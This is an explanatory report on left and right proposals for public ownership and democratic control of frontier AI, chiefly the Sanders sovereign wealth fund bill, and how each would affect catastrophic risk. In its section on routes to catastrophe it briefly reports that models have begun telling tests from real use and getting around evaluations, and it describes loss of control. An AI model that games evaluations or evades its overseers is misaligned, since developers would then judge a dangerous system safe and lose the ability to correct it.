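# Public ownership and democratic control of AI: the proposals and what they would change about catastrophic risk

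## What do power-centered critics want to change, and how could that affect catastrophic risk?

Public ownership and democratic control of AI are proposals to change who holds power over it. Public ownership means that a government or other public body holds all or part of an AI developer's equity or assets. Democratic control means that the people AI affects, or bodies answerable to them, can make or block decisions about it, whoever owns it. Both proposals mainly concern frontier AI, meaning the most capable current general-purpose models and the few companies that train them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI.

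Power-centered critics, the writers and organisations who advocate public ownership and democratic control of AI, hold that the main problem with AI is who owns and directs it, and that technical fixes don't change that. Most of them are on the political left, but support for public ownership has spread beyond it. US Senator Bernie Sanders, in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, announced a bill to give the public a direct stake in the largest American AI companies, and Fortune (2026) reported that President Donald Trump had "effectively endorsed the premise".

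AI safety researchers have a different worry, that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, meaning very large, hard-to-reverse harm from loss of control, misuse, conflict or a seizure of power. Few of the critics' remedies are mainly intended to reduce that risk. Each would still affect it, because changing who runs an AI developer can change how fast it builds, how much it spends on safety and who gets the finished model.

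### The diagnosis

Maximilian Kasy, an economist at Oxford, gave the argument its most systematic form in his book *The Means of Prediction* (2025) and restated it in a research brief, *The Means of Prediction and the Production Function of AI* (2026). He starts from the textbook definition of AI as a system that maximizes some measurable objective. For example, an employer's screening program predicts which job applicants are likely to unionize, and a social media feed predicts which posts will hold a user's attention. Somebody chose each of those goals. When such systems cause an outcry, Kasy argues, it is usually because they achieved the goal and other people object to it. Jacobin's *Humanity Needs Democratic Control of AI* (2025), a review of the book, applied this argument to an algorithm that denied thousands of Black applicants fair mortgage approvals in 2019, and called the result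 a design choice.

Kasy argues that the choice belongs to whoever controls the "means of prediction": data, computing power, expertise and energy. He says few people control them, partly because of scaling laws, the empirical curves that relate a language model's errors to the resources used to train it. The curve that Google DeepMind researchers proposed in 2022 has the form L = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28, where L is the expected prediction error, N is the number of parameters in the model, D is the amount of training text, and E is the error that remains at any scale because language is never fully predictable. With those exponents, halving the part of the error that comes from model size takes a model nearly eight times as large, and halving the part that comes from data takes about twelve times as much text. Returns diminish, but they were predictable enough for companies with billions to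 spend to invest in scale, and in Kasy's account those companies crowded out universities and everyone else without a commercial backer.

Kasy also rejects individual data rights as a remedy. Machine learning finds patterns across many people, so a person who withholds their records barely changes what a model can predict about them. In a favorable review of the book, MIT economist David Autor (2026) singled out Kasy's comparison with the enclosure of common land in England. Enclosure raised farm output and enriched large landowners, but the people who lost the commons had almost no say. Kasy argues that the remedy has to be collective, with the people affected by algorithmic decisions sharing in making them, including in workplaces and companies.

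The AI Now Institute, a research organisation in New York, reached a similar conclusion from AI's record in banking, hiring and criminal justice. Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025) wrote in *Artificial Power*, the institute's annual report, that AI is "predominantly used on us, not by us". People judged by these systems often cannot see them, let alone contest the result. *Artificial Power* is less concerned with whether ChatGPT is useful than with whether OpenAI's "unaccountable power" is good for society. It also described the industry as a bubble built on technology with fatal flaws. That mid-2025 judgment has held up poorly, but the argument about power does not depend on it. The report says that argument holds "whether or not the technology even works well".

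Both accounts leave little room for safety work as AI companies practise it. Kasy thinks "value alignment", the effort to make AI systems pursue human values, misdescribes conflicts between people. The AI Now Institute complains that prominent stories about existential risk are "often disconnected from people's material realities". They have a strong point, because even if a company's safety team succeeds completely and its model reliably does what the company wants, the same few executives still decide what that is.

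The weakness in Kasy's definition is its assumption that an AI system pursues the objective its owner chose. Much of the fear about loss of control is that training will produce a system that does something else and nobody will notice in time. After the chatbot Grok generated Nazi propaganda, Elon Musk blamed an engineering fault, saying that it had been "too compliant to user prompts". Autor thinks this excuse hides the owner's interests, and he may be right. But if Musk's explanation was even partly true, a public owner would have inherited the same fault along with the company. Tao (2026), in *From Democratic Control to Generative Risk*, also noted that Kasy's book concentrates on predictive systems and leaves open what happens with generative AI and with agentic AI, which carries out tasks over many steps on its own initiative.

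### Owning, deciding and benefiting

The critics disagree about what a change of ownership would achieve. Cecilia Rikap, an economist at University College London, responded to the American nationalization plans in *AI Is a Product of Humanity. Humanity Should Own AI* (Jacobin, July 2026). She supports public ownership as compensation for the creative and scientific work that went into AI, but she denies that it would give the public control.

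Rikap's example is SpaceX, where Musk holds about 42 percent of the equity but 80 to 85 percent of the votes, because his shares carry ten times the voting power of ordinary ones. Meta, Alphabet and Palantir also have more than one class of share. In a simplified case, a company has 100 shares, of which the founder holds 42 with ten votes each and other investors hold 58 with one vote each. The founder has 420 of the 478 votes, or 88 percent. If the company then issues 100 new one-vote shares to a public fund, the public owns half the company but has only 17 percent of the votes. The founder's stake falls to 21 percent, but he keeps 73 percent of the votes and wins every ballot. A law could avoid this by attaching more votes to the public's shares or by abolishing the founder's extra votes. Otherwise, Rikap is right that the fund would be a spectator. In her view, it could not keep OpenAI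 from selling advanced models to the military, or persuade Anthropic to stop building models that might cause a cybersecurity disaster.

A company can also control another without owning it. Amazon, Microsoft and Google run the cloud services that AI start-ups use to train and sell their models, so they can steer start-ups in which they own little or nothing. A fund that bought shares only in the start-ups would have no stake in these cloud providers.

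A public stake in AI companies could give citizens a share of the profits instead of control. Tech Policy Press observed that the companies might resist nationalization in public but still welcome a state stake of 1, 2 or 5 percent as "political insurance". Executives would go on making decisions as before.

Jacobin's *Don't Just Nationalize AI. Democratize It* takes the point about control further, agreeing with Rikap that the left too often treats democratization as a matter of public ownership alone. It also reports her charge that an American scheme falls into a "nationalist trap", since people all over the world supplied the data. The essay expresses doubt that elected officials should run AI. Its test is instead who is affected by AI's development, and how deeply, which puts workers whose jobs AI may take over near the top. For software that sets shifts in a warehouse, the test identifies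 a specific group with a clear interest. The test is harder to apply to catastrophic risk. An engineered pandemic or an uncontrollable AI system would affect everyone alive, most of them outside the developer's country, and no existing body represents them. The test also provides no way to weigh a near-certain harm to some people against a small chance of a far worse harm to everyone.

The table sorts the main remedies by what each would change.

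| Remedy | Who owns | Who decides | Who receives the gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public stakes in companies | The public, in part | Existing management, unless the public's shares carry enough votes | A public fund, in part |
| Full nationalization | The state | The government and its appointees | The treasury; citizens only if the government passes the money on |
| Public boards | No change | The board, if its decisions bind the company | No change |
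| Worker codetermination (legal rights to share in a firm's decisions) | No change | Management together with workers | No change, unless workers bargain for a share |
| Public laboratories | A public body, for its own models only | That body | Users of the public service |
| Cooperatives | Members, for their own models only | Members | Members |
| International laboratories | Member states jointly | Member states, under the voting rule they agree | Member states, under the treaty |

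Public laboratories belong to a wider idea called public AI. Schneier, Hubbard and Nazir, in *Policy 101*, define it to include both publicly owned data, computing and models and utility-style regulation of private AI companies, so the label can cover measures that transfer no ownership. Cooperatives appeal most to people who distrust the state. Internet Policy Review's *AI as commons* calls for shared computing cooperatives and legal recognition of community ownership. Tortorici and Scholz (2026), in *Socialist Co-Ops Against Silicon Valley Empires*, doubt that public agencies weakened by years of cuts could deliver the transformation others expect. Jacobin's *Put AI Under Social Ownership for Social Purposes* (2026) proposes purpose trusts, a variant not in the table, which would hold AI assets for a stated public purpose. Several trusts with different purposes could coexist.

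### Routes to catastrophe

Loss of control means that an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they cannot stop or correct it. Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024) quotes Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, as saying that it should be a crime to try to create AI that "could overpower us" and is designed to pursue its own interests. Developers could also lose control of a system they did not design that way. According to Links' *The silent bomb*, a socialist essay from September 2026, the International AI Safety Report warns that models have begun to distinguish tests from real use and to get around evaluations. A developer may therefore judge a dangerous system to be safe. This hazard comes from the technology and the limits of testing, so a change of ownership does not remove it.

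Misuse can happen without such a failure, because the model does exactly what its user asks. For example, a person or group gets hold of a capable model and uses it to attack computer networks or to help make a biological weapon.

Racing makes both of these more likely, because developers or states cut their safety effort when they fear that a rival will get there first. Critics and safety researchers nearly agree on this. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down and proposed outside evaluators, a common standards body and an international agreement that includes China. Links took the appeal as an admission that companies cannot stop alone, and blamed "the structure of ownership and competition". The AI Now Institute is more suspicious of race talk. It argues that the story of a US-China arms race brings American firms state patronage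 and lets them present demands for accountability as a threat to the nation. These readings are compatible, since a company can face real pressure from rivals and also find that pressure convenient.

Critics have the most to say about the risk of power concentration, in which a small group gains control over others that ordinary checks can no longer correct. Nathan Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, call the concentration of power, wealth and control among tech oligarchs AI's most urgent risk. They have company executives in mind, but a government could also seize this kind of control, and it would start from a stronger position because it has an army and a police force. According to Fortune, David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, made this objection when he warned that nationalization would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" already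 under way.

The last route is gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence without a malicious person or a rogue AI causing it. Governments and employers heed ordinary people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over the work and more of the participation in public life, that need shrinks, and people's influence may shrink with it until they can no longer win it back. A yearly payment from a public AI fund would replace some lost wages but restore little of the lost bargaining power, since recipients would depend on whoever authorizes the payment.

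### Four questions for every remedy

The effect of changing who runs an AI developer depends partly on what the new decision-maker wants. Reducing the chance of losing control of AI usually requires releasing models later or using computing power for tests instead of products. A finance ministry that counts on AI dividends may dislike those tradeoffs as much as a private investor does, and a defense ministry may want the most capable model as soon as possible. Jacobin's *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (2026) says that companies design AI to cheapen labor and concentrate power, and that nationalization does nothing to change this. That claim is too sweeping, since a new owner can order a different product, but advocates of nationalization still need to explain why the new owner would. Good motives are also not enough if nobody knows how to make the model safe.

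The proposals would affect competition between AI developers in different ways. A rule or public board that binds only one company leaves its competitors free to overtake it. Full nationalization could end the race within a country, but it could also alarm other governments. A new public laboratory adds another developer, which matters a good deal if it trains frontier models but little if it builds modest models for schools and hospitals.

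The risk of misuse depends mostly on who can obtain the model. Some remedies would keep it inside one institution. Others would publish its trained parameters, a practice known as open weights, so that anyone could download, run and modify it. Publication ends the owner's monopoly and cannot be undone. It can therefore weaken concentrated power while increasing proliferation, the spread of dangerous capabilities to people whom nobody can deter or monitor.

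Ownership affects who can remove the people in charge of an AI company. At SpaceX, no one can in practice remove Musk without his consent. Voters can dismiss a government that owns an AI company, as long as elections stay fair and the government does not use the company's models to skew them. A public board or a workers' council may have the legal right to dismiss managers but lack the information to know when it should, because the managers run the systems and write the reports.

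## What would public ownership of the AI companies change?

Sanders's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, introduced on June 18, 2026, would place half the ownership of the country's large AI businesses in a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund that holds assets on the public's behalf. Governments usually buy the assets in such a fund, but this one would get its shares through a tax that companies pay in stock. The plan comes from two law professors, Bearer-Friend and Polcz. In *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*, they argue that the tax would raise revenue and redistribute wealth like other taxes, and would also give the public a voice inside the companies.

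### The tax and who would pay it

Each company would have to issue new shares until the Treasury held 50 percent of the total. The American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* explains that a company with 100 shares would have to create another 100 for the Treasury, rather than hand over 50 existing ones. Existing shareholders would keep their shares but own half as much of the company as before.

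The fund would receive half of every class of share, including the founders' shares with extra votes. In the simplified SpaceX example, the fund would get 42 ten-vote shares and 58 ordinary ones, or 478 of the 956 votes. The founder's share of the votes would fall from 88 percent to 44 percent. Rikap's warning that the public could own half of a company and still lose every shareholder vote therefore doesn't apply to this bill.

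Under the same rule, a company that later sold new shares to investors, or gave them to employees, would owe the fund an equal number. This would make raising money by selling shares expensive. Suppose a company worth $200 billion, half of it already in the fund, raises $20 billion from new investors. The fund's half rises from $100 billion to $110 billion, although the fund has paid nothing. The extra $10 billion comes out of the existing private shareholders' holdings, so they lose 50 cents for every dollar the company raises. AI developers depend on outside money to pay for larger training runs, so this clause might slow them more than anything the fund's managers voted for, though they could partly get around it by borrowing.

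The tax would apply to any company that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI data centers, AI chips and other computing equipment, advanced robotics, or models trained with at least 10^25 computing operations. It would therefore include the cloud and chip companies that a fund limited to start-ups would leave out. Including them helps explain the fund's size, which Sanders puts at $7 trillion. The People's Policy Project, a left-wing think tank, estimates that the public's half of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's Gemini business would be worth over $1 trillion. Much of the rest would have to come from companies like Nvidia.

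The threshold is a poor test of danger because it measures sales. A well-funded laboratory that sells nothing could train the most dangerous model in the country and owe no tax.

Companies with both AI and other businesses would have 90 days to separate them. Google would have to spin off Gemini, and the fund would take half of the new company. An independent Gemini would lose funding from Google's advertising profits, so it might do smaller training runs or rush out products to replace the money. Companies that underpaid would owe 60 percent of their equity instead of 50. Moving its legal headquarters abroad would not exempt a company whose managers and main operations stayed in the United States.

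### Blocking and acting

A seven-member Independent Commission for Democratic AI would manage the fund and vote its shares. The president would appoint the commissioners to five-year terms with the Senate's consent, choosing four from lists provided by the Senate majority leader and three from lists provided by the Speaker of the House. No more than four could belong to one party. The president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, though a president who claims full control of the executive branch would presumably contest that limit.

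The official summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* describes the holder of the commission's AI seat as "representing AI safety expertise", but the bill requires only experience in the "development, deployment, or governance" of AI. Someone who had sold chatbots and never worked on safety would qualify. The bill also excludes anyone who worked for a covered company in the previous two years. This is a sensible guard against conflicts of interest, but it rules out most of the people who know how the leading companies currently test their models, including those companies' safety researchers. Another commissioner would represent public safety or national security, but the bill doesn't require any commissioner to know about the risk of losing control of an AI system.

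The commission would have five goals: worker welfare, public safety, fair competition among AI companies, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. The bill doesn't rank them, so commissioners would have to decide what to do when a delay protected the public but threatened a company's finances. The fund's directors could pursue these goals, including public safety, even at the other shareholders' expense, and nobody could sue them for it. A director of an ordinary company who held back a lucrative model would have less legal protection.

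In his op-ed, Sanders promised the government "an equal representation on each company's board". The bill is vaguer, directing the commission to elect directors "in the largest number" that its shares allow. That number depends on each company's election rules.

With half the votes, the fund can defeat any proposal, but if every shareholder votes, it cannot pass one without help. In practice it would often have a majority, because some investors don't vote and companies usually count only the shares present at the meeting. If a tenth of the private shares go unvoted, the fund has 50 of every 95 votes, or about 53 percent. Mergers generally need a majority of all shares, so the fund would need one other investor to vote with it.

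Shareholders rarely vote on whether to train or release a model. Managers decide that, under the board's supervision. If the fund's directors held exactly half the seats on a board, they could refuse a new data center contract or a new issue of shares, because both need the board's approval. They could not replace the chief executive, order more safety tests or stop a training run that had already begun, because a tied vote leaves the company doing whatever it was doing before. Sanders said in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, his office's announcement of the bill, that Americans "must have the ability to slow it down", but a company that is already racing doesn't need a vote to continue. The drafters could fix this by giving the fund one share more than half and a guaranteed majority of directors.

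### The dividend

Sanders's office expects the fund to pay out 5 percent of its value each year. A $7 trillion fund would pay out $350 billion, or about $1,000 for each of roughly 340 million people. The bill only authorizes Congress to appropriate the money, so Congress would still have to vote for the payments, and no payment could require the fund to sell shares. Sanders said the money would come from company dividends but admitted that many AI companies don't make a profit (Roll Call, *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*).

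The dividend has a bigger problem than current losses. The fund would own only half of each company, so to deliver $350 billion to it, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion in total, with the other half going to private shareholders. IANS's *US bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies* (2026), a news agency story about a Congressional Research Service report, gives a projection of nearly $600 billion for all AI-related investment in the United States in 2026. The companies could hardly pay Sanders's dividend and keep building at that rate unless they borrowed enormous sums or their profits grew very quickly. The commission could let the companies reinvest and send out much smaller checks, or insist on the full amount and unintentionally slow frontier development.

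Sanders also told the Associated Press that the public would lose nothing even if the AI bubble burst (*Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership*, 2026). The public would pay nothing for its stake, so it would have no purchase price to lose, but a family that had come to rely on the payment could lose income.

### Would a state that profits from AI promote it?

Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier share the senator's aims but think that public ownership would turn the government into the industry's ally. They argue that if Nvidia's growth from $5 trillion to $10 trillion doubled the value of the public's holding, the fund's managers would support chip sales at home and abroad as eagerly as any private investor. They expect the government to remove regulations and suppress competition for the same reason.

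To estimate the size of the temptation, suppose that the government orders a pause in training new models and AI valuations fall by 20 percent. The fund shrinks from $7 trillion to $5.6 trillion, and the yearly payout falls from $350 billion to $280 billion. Each person loses about $200 a year, or about $800 for a family of four. That is a small loss compared with a catastrophe, but voters would notice the missing money and would never see the catastrophe that the pause had prevented.

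Some people who worry about catastrophic risk disputed the objection. ScienceMon (2026), in *Is Bernie's AI sovereign wealth fund proposal good or bad*, put the question to the Effective Altruism Forum, where many readers work on AI safety. One commenter, Matrice Jacobine, called the profit argument "very weak" because the American economy already depends on AI companies doing well. But public ownership would increase that dependence considerably. The 21 percent federal corporate tax already gives the government a claim on 21 cents of each dollar of taxable profit. If the government also owned half the company, it would have a claim on half of the remaining 79 cents, for a total of about 60 cents.

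Matrice Jacobine also doubted that a pause would hurt the companies, arguing that training ever larger models keeps them from making money. That may be right about their cash, since a pause would end some of their largest expenses. But investors value these companies mainly for what they might later earn from better models, and the bill ties the payout to market value.

Both sides cite Norway. Sanders and Schneier write that its sovereign wealth fund has failed to steer the oil companies it invests in, and that dependence on oil money has held back Norway's climate policy. Matrice Jacobine replied that oil funds haven't stopped Norway, or even the Gulf states, from taking the move to clean energy seriously.

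Part of the disagreement comes from treating two kinds of public ownership as one. Norway's wealth fund owns small stakes in many companies and, according to TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants*, may hold no more than 10 percent of any of them. The Norwegian state separately owns 67 percent of the oil company Equinor, and the People's Policy Project points out that Sanders's plan is much closer to Equinor than to the fund. Norway has promoted electric cars at home while continuing to produce and export oil. A government that owned half of the AI industry might similarly pay for safety research and testing but resist a pause that cut into its income. However, the United States also keeps drilling, and its oil companies are private, so Norway's example doesn't show how much of the reluctance to cut production comes from state ownership and how much from having oil.

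The profit argument is more convincing about Congress than about the fund. Sanders and Schneier compare the fund to public pension funds, whose legal duty to earn returns crowds out their other aims. The bill, which appeared ten days after they published, removes that duty from the fund's directors. But members of Congress would still both write the safety laws and decide how to spend the dividend. Older state industries had the same conflict between owning a dangerous technology and regulating it.

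Sanders and Schneier would raise money by taxing data centers' energy use or AI output, and would gain influence separately, through an AI public option, a publicly run service that private companies would have to match. Their taxes have a weaker version of the same problem, because the government would collect more when people use more AI.

The People's Policy Project rejects this line of criticism. It notes that critics accuse state owners of caring both too much and too little about profit, and it argues that the outcome depends on what the officials in charge want. That is fair, but the dividend would affect what they want. Michael Dickens, another commenter on the forum, worried that the dividend would also make the public less hostile to AI, when that hostility might otherwise lead to safety laws. He guessed that people would still dislike AI.

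### One owner in every company

One clear benefit Dickens listed is that public ownership would reduce the companies' incentive to race. This draws on the economic theory of common ownership, where the same investor owns shares in competing companies.

Suppose that company A can release a model three months early by skipping some tests. The early release would earn it $10 billion, of which $9 billion comes from customers who would otherwise have gone to company B. Skipping the tests also adds $2 billion in expected losses from accidents. An investor who owns only A gains $8 billion and wants the early release. A fund that owns half of both companies would rather wait, because the two companies together lose $1 billion ($10 billion minus $9 billion minus $2 billion) and the fund's share of that loss is $500 million.

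Economists usually worry about this effect, because companies with the same owners have less reason to cut prices or improve their products. The American Action Forum, a free-market think tank, makes this criticism of the bill and calls common ownership "generally illegal". That overstates the law. Section 8 of the Clayton Act, which it cites, prohibits the same person from serving as a director or officer of two competitors, and index funds own shares in competing companies throughout the American economy. Weaker competition is also what makes the plan attractive to people worried about racing.

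Public ownership would leave some incentives to race. Private investors would still own the other half of each company, and many would own shares in only one. Executives whose pay depends on their own company's stock would still want it to win. The fund would own no part of Chinese developers, so it would gain when American companies beat them. Dickens acknowledged that public ownership gives the government a reason to race, although he thought governments respond to incentives differently.

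The bill may prevent the commission from making all the AI companies slow down together, which is where having one owner would help most. It forbids the commission to use its votes in competing companies in any way that "coordinates, or has the effect of coordinating," their competitive conduct. AI companies compete partly on how soon they release better models, so using the commission's directors to delay the next model at OpenAI, Anthropic and Gemini by six months would have that effect, whatever the purpose. A court might accept that a common safety standard isn't competitive conduct, but a cautious commission wouldn't want to rely on that. The American Action Forum doubts that anyone could enforce the ban, since directors with the same five goals will tend to vote alike. Under the ban, the commission could still block one company's model on evidence about that model, but this wouldn't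 stop the others from pulling ahead. An exception for safety measures would allow the commission to delay them all.

### A smaller stake

OpenAI's proposal would give the public far less. According to Fortune, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had privately suggested a government stake well before Sanders went public. In April 2026 the company proposed a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a share in AI-driven growth, and in July the Financial Times reported that Altman had suggested a 5 percent stake. According to the summary of that report in Avcioglu (2026), *OpenAI proposes 5% stake for US government amid Washington pressure*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other developers might give up similar stakes, though it was unclear whether they would agree. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company* said the model was the Alaska Permanent Fund,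 which pays residents a yearly dividend from oil wealth.

At OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion, a 5 percent stake is worth about $42.6 billion. At the payout rate Sanders uses, it would pay each American about $6 a year. Adding a 5 percent stake in Anthropic, recently valued at $965 billion, would raise the payment to about $13 a year, which is too little to give people much reason to oppose a pause in AI development.

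The greater risk is the bargain between the companies and the administration. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) noted that the stake would give the government a financial interest in release decisions while the White House was still deciding when OpenAI could release its most powerful models widely. An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that it looked like a "political move" to gain favor. Bearer-Friend and Polcz go further and call a voluntary deal a bribe to stall regulation. They expect it to involve non-voting shares, or a revenue-sharing contract that a later administration could cancel. Such a deal would create some of the conflict of interest that Sanders and Schneier describe without giving the public any of the control that Sanders wants.

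### Taking over failed companies

In August 2026 Schneier and Nathan Sanders, who had preferred taxes and a public option to a stake in successful companies, proposed taking over failed ones. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, they argue that the two companies may never earn a lasting profit because models are expensive to train, lose their value within months and face free competitors. If the companies collapse, Schneier and Sanders want the government to split each into a research side and a computing side. The research side would become something like a national laboratory under congressional oversight. The computing side would operate like a water or power utility, with local or regional ownership and regulated fees.

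This plan deals with racing more directly than the Sanders bill does. One owner would run both laboratories, with no rule against coordinating them and no private shareholders to outvote. Schneier and Sanders want to end the "perpetually dueling training runs" and limit training according to its cost and public benefit. They would also stop pursuing artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can do, in favor of useful tools. A government that kept to this would stop two of the leading developers from advancing the state of the art.

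But the other developers could carry on. Schneier and Sanders would cut researchers' pay to civil service levels and let anyone who objected leave. Some of the best safety researchers would probably go to Google, Meta or xAI, along with the people who know how to build the most capable models. Schneier and Sanders also hope that the most important models will become "open", but they don't discuss what a hostile user could do with them.

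The condition for the plan has not yet arisen, and valuations near a trillion dollars suggest that investors don't expect it soon. A crash would divide the plan's natural supporters. Leading House progressives drafted a resolution in late October against giving public money to AI companies facing collapse, according to Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Let History Repeat Itself'*. The plan is compatible with that resolution only if the government acquires the laboratories cheaply, after the shareholders have taken their losses.

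### The free-market objections

The R Street Institute, another free-market think tank, opposes every version of these plans, from Sanders's 50 percent public stake to Altman's 5 percent. It argues that officials would choose which companies and methods to support, and that companies would compete for political favor. Its best historical example is the board that once regulated American airline routes and fares. The economist Alfred Kahn, whom President Carter appointed to help fix the board, concluded that the airlines had captured it so thoroughly that the government should abolish it. Sanders and Schneier, who are on the left, have a similar fear.

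The American Action Forum warns that government directors would slow "the current rapid pace of innovation". Someone who fears a catastrophe might welcome that, since safety researchers would have more time. R Street's argument about foreign competition is a stronger objection, because a tax on American companies slows only those companies. If Chinese developers caught up as a result, Washington might abandon the safety measures that public ownership was supposed to allow.

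R Street also worries that officials on a company's board could threaten free speech by pressuring it over what its chatbot tells people. It points to US Steel, where the Trump administration used a special government share to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. The People's Policy Project cites the same case as reassurance. It argues that if saving a steel plant is the most significant thing Trump has done with the government's shareholdings, public ownership in bad hands isn't much to worry about. It adds that Trump made Anthropic shut down its Fable model without the government owning any of the company.

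That reply shows that a president already has great power over AI companies, which is a poor reason to give him more. AI can also answer millions of people's questions and find weaknesses in a rival's computer network, which a steel mill can't. The bill does include some protection, since the commission would have to publish its shareholder votes every quarter and Congress would control the lists of candidates. Bearer-Friend and Polcz argue that a commission with fixed rules would also be safer for the companies than deals that depend on the president's mood. Such deals are becoming common. In November 2026, the Cato Institute's *President Trump’s Equity Deals and the Senate Defense Bill* counted 41 companies in which the administration had acquired or announced a stake, 22 of them still at the announcement stage.

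### Where the bill stands

The bill, S. 4825, went to the Senate Finance Committee. In August BillTrack50, a legislative tracking service, listed Sanders as the bill's only sponsor. Roll Call judged it unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in the November midterms (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026), but the bill will expire when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and Sanders would have to reintroduce it. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), expects the new majorities to press for laws on frontier model safety and workers' welfare, but considers their prospects uncertain while Trump is president. Trump likes the idea of a public stake, but Bearer-Friend and Polcz report that his administration has been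 working on a voluntary version.

The Congressional Research Service warned that if a later Congress passed the bill, companies or their shareholders could challenge it as unconstitutional. Bearer-Friend and Polcz rely on a 1929 case in which the Supreme Court let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells because shells were ordinary articles of commerce. A tax that takes half of a company's equity and votes would be much harder to defend.

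## Are publicly owned operators of dangerous technology safer?

Supporters of public ownership often assume that an AI developer would take fewer risks if it didn't have to earn a profit. The Sanders bill relies on that assumption when it lets the fund's directors put public safety ahead of returns. There is little experience with state-owned AI companies to test the assumption against, but governments have run power plants, hospitals, waterworks and plutonium factories for decades, and researchers have compared some of these operations with private ones.

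### Air and water rules

Konisky and Teodoro (2016), in *When Governments Regulate Governments*, studied how 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals complied with the US Clean Air Act from 2000 to 2011, and how 4,277 water utilities complied with the Safe Drinking Water Act from 2010 to 2013. Governments owned 11 percent of the power plants, 18 percent of the hospitals and 89 percent of the water utilities. They chose these industries because public and private facilities in them do much the same work. Their regressions adjusted for factors including state, year, past violations, local incomes and facility size.

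Public facilities broke the rules more often on all four measures.

| Violation | Average for all facilities | Public facilities compared with private ones |
|---|---|---|
| Any breach of the Clean Air Act | About 11 percent of plants and hospitals a year | 9 percent more likely |
| Serious or persistent breach of the Clean Air Act | About 5 percent a year | 20 percent more likely |
| Excess contaminants or missing water treatment | 0.15 per utility a year | 14 percent more |
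| Failure to test water or report the results | 0.69 per utility a year | 29 percent more |

The absolute differences are small. For every 1,000 power plants and hospitals, public ownership would add about 10 violators a year. For every 1,000 water utilities, it would add about 20 health violations and 180 failures to test or report. Konisky and Teodoro consider the failures to test or report a better guide to management than the health violations, because a utility that draws on a polluted river can exceed a contaminant limit through no fault of its own. These failures also most closely match a common worry about AI, that a developer who skips a test may never learn that its model is dangerous.

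Regulators were also more lenient with public violators. A public power plant or hospital that violated the Clean Air Act was about 20 percent less likely than a private one to pay a financial penalty. The other differences in enforcement also favored public facilities, but they were small enough to be due to chance.

Some evidence is more favorable to public owners. When Konisky and Teodoro added every other large source of air pollution to the sample, the gap between public and private facilities was no longer statistically significant. In 2008, Scott Wallsten and Katrina Kosec compared American water systems and concluded that ownership made little difference, though Konisky and Teodoro think the two sets of results broadly agree after accounting for the methods. Public hospitals and utilities may also have the hardest jobs because they must serve places that private companies avoid.

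Most of the public facilities were local, and a town waterworks that can't get permission to raise its prices has a different problem from a well-funded federal AI laboratory. The pattern also held for federal facilities, but the sample had only 15 federal power plants and 49 federal hospitals. Konisky himself warned against simplistic conclusions, according to Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015).

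### Why regulators go easy on the state

Konisky and Teodoro explain the gap with a model in which an operator obeys a rule if obeying costs less than the penalty it expects. Suppose a pollution filter costs $4 million and the penalty for operating without it is $10 million. A private plant that sees a 50 percent chance of paying the penalty expects to lose $5 million without the filter, so it buys one. A city-owned plant might put the chance at 30 percent, because it has political allies who can get penalties cancelled. It expects to lose only $3 million, so it doesn't buy one. Its manager may also have to persuade elected officials to raise prices or fund the filter, while a private company can often pass the cost on to its customers.

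Regulators also have reasons to be lenient with public agencies. The public ultimately pays any fine, and the threat of closure is often not credible. As Konisky and Teodoro point out, the Environmental Protection Agency could hardly shut down the US Navy for polluting. Similarly, fining a federal AI laboratory would move money from one government account to another, and a regulator could not easily close a laboratory that the military relied on.

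A public operator can also get the law changed. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned power company, lost a series of administrative and court disputes over whether its Tellico Dam had to comply with environmental laws, including the Endangered Species Act. Congress then exempted the dam. James Q. Wilson and Patricia Rachal concluded in 1977 that "large-scale public enterprise and widespread public regulation may be incompatible". They suggested that people who want more regulation may have to leave daily management in private hands. Robert Durant, who studied the TVA's resistance to clean air and water rules, was more optimistic that a government could learn to regulate itself.

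Private companies also lobby for exemptions, and the largest AI companies are good at it. But they have to persuade the government to take their side, whereas a state-owned company is already part of the government.

### Reactors run for profit

If the profit motive made operators careless, safety should have suffered when American nuclear reactors began to compete on price. From the late 1990s, utilities with regulated prices sold about half of the country's reactors to independent companies that sold power on the open market. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman 2014) compares the change in safety at the reactors that were sold with the change at those that weren't, a method called difference-in-differences. Because the unsold reactors show the national trend, the comparison can separate the effect of the sales from improvements across the industry.

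Safety improved after the sales. In her summary of the research, Hausman reported fewer unplanned power changes, fewer fires, fewer serious enforcement actions and less radiation exposure for workers. The estimates were imprecise because unsafe events are rare. Reactors also produced more electricity after the sales, which one might expect to cause more accidents.

Hausman's explanation is that accidents cost the new owners money. NBER's *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency in the U.S. Nuclear Power Industry* estimates that a typical plant makes about $120,000 in profit from an extra hour of operation, so a one-week shutdown would cost its owner about $20 million. Under the old system, customers paid much of the cost of poor performance.

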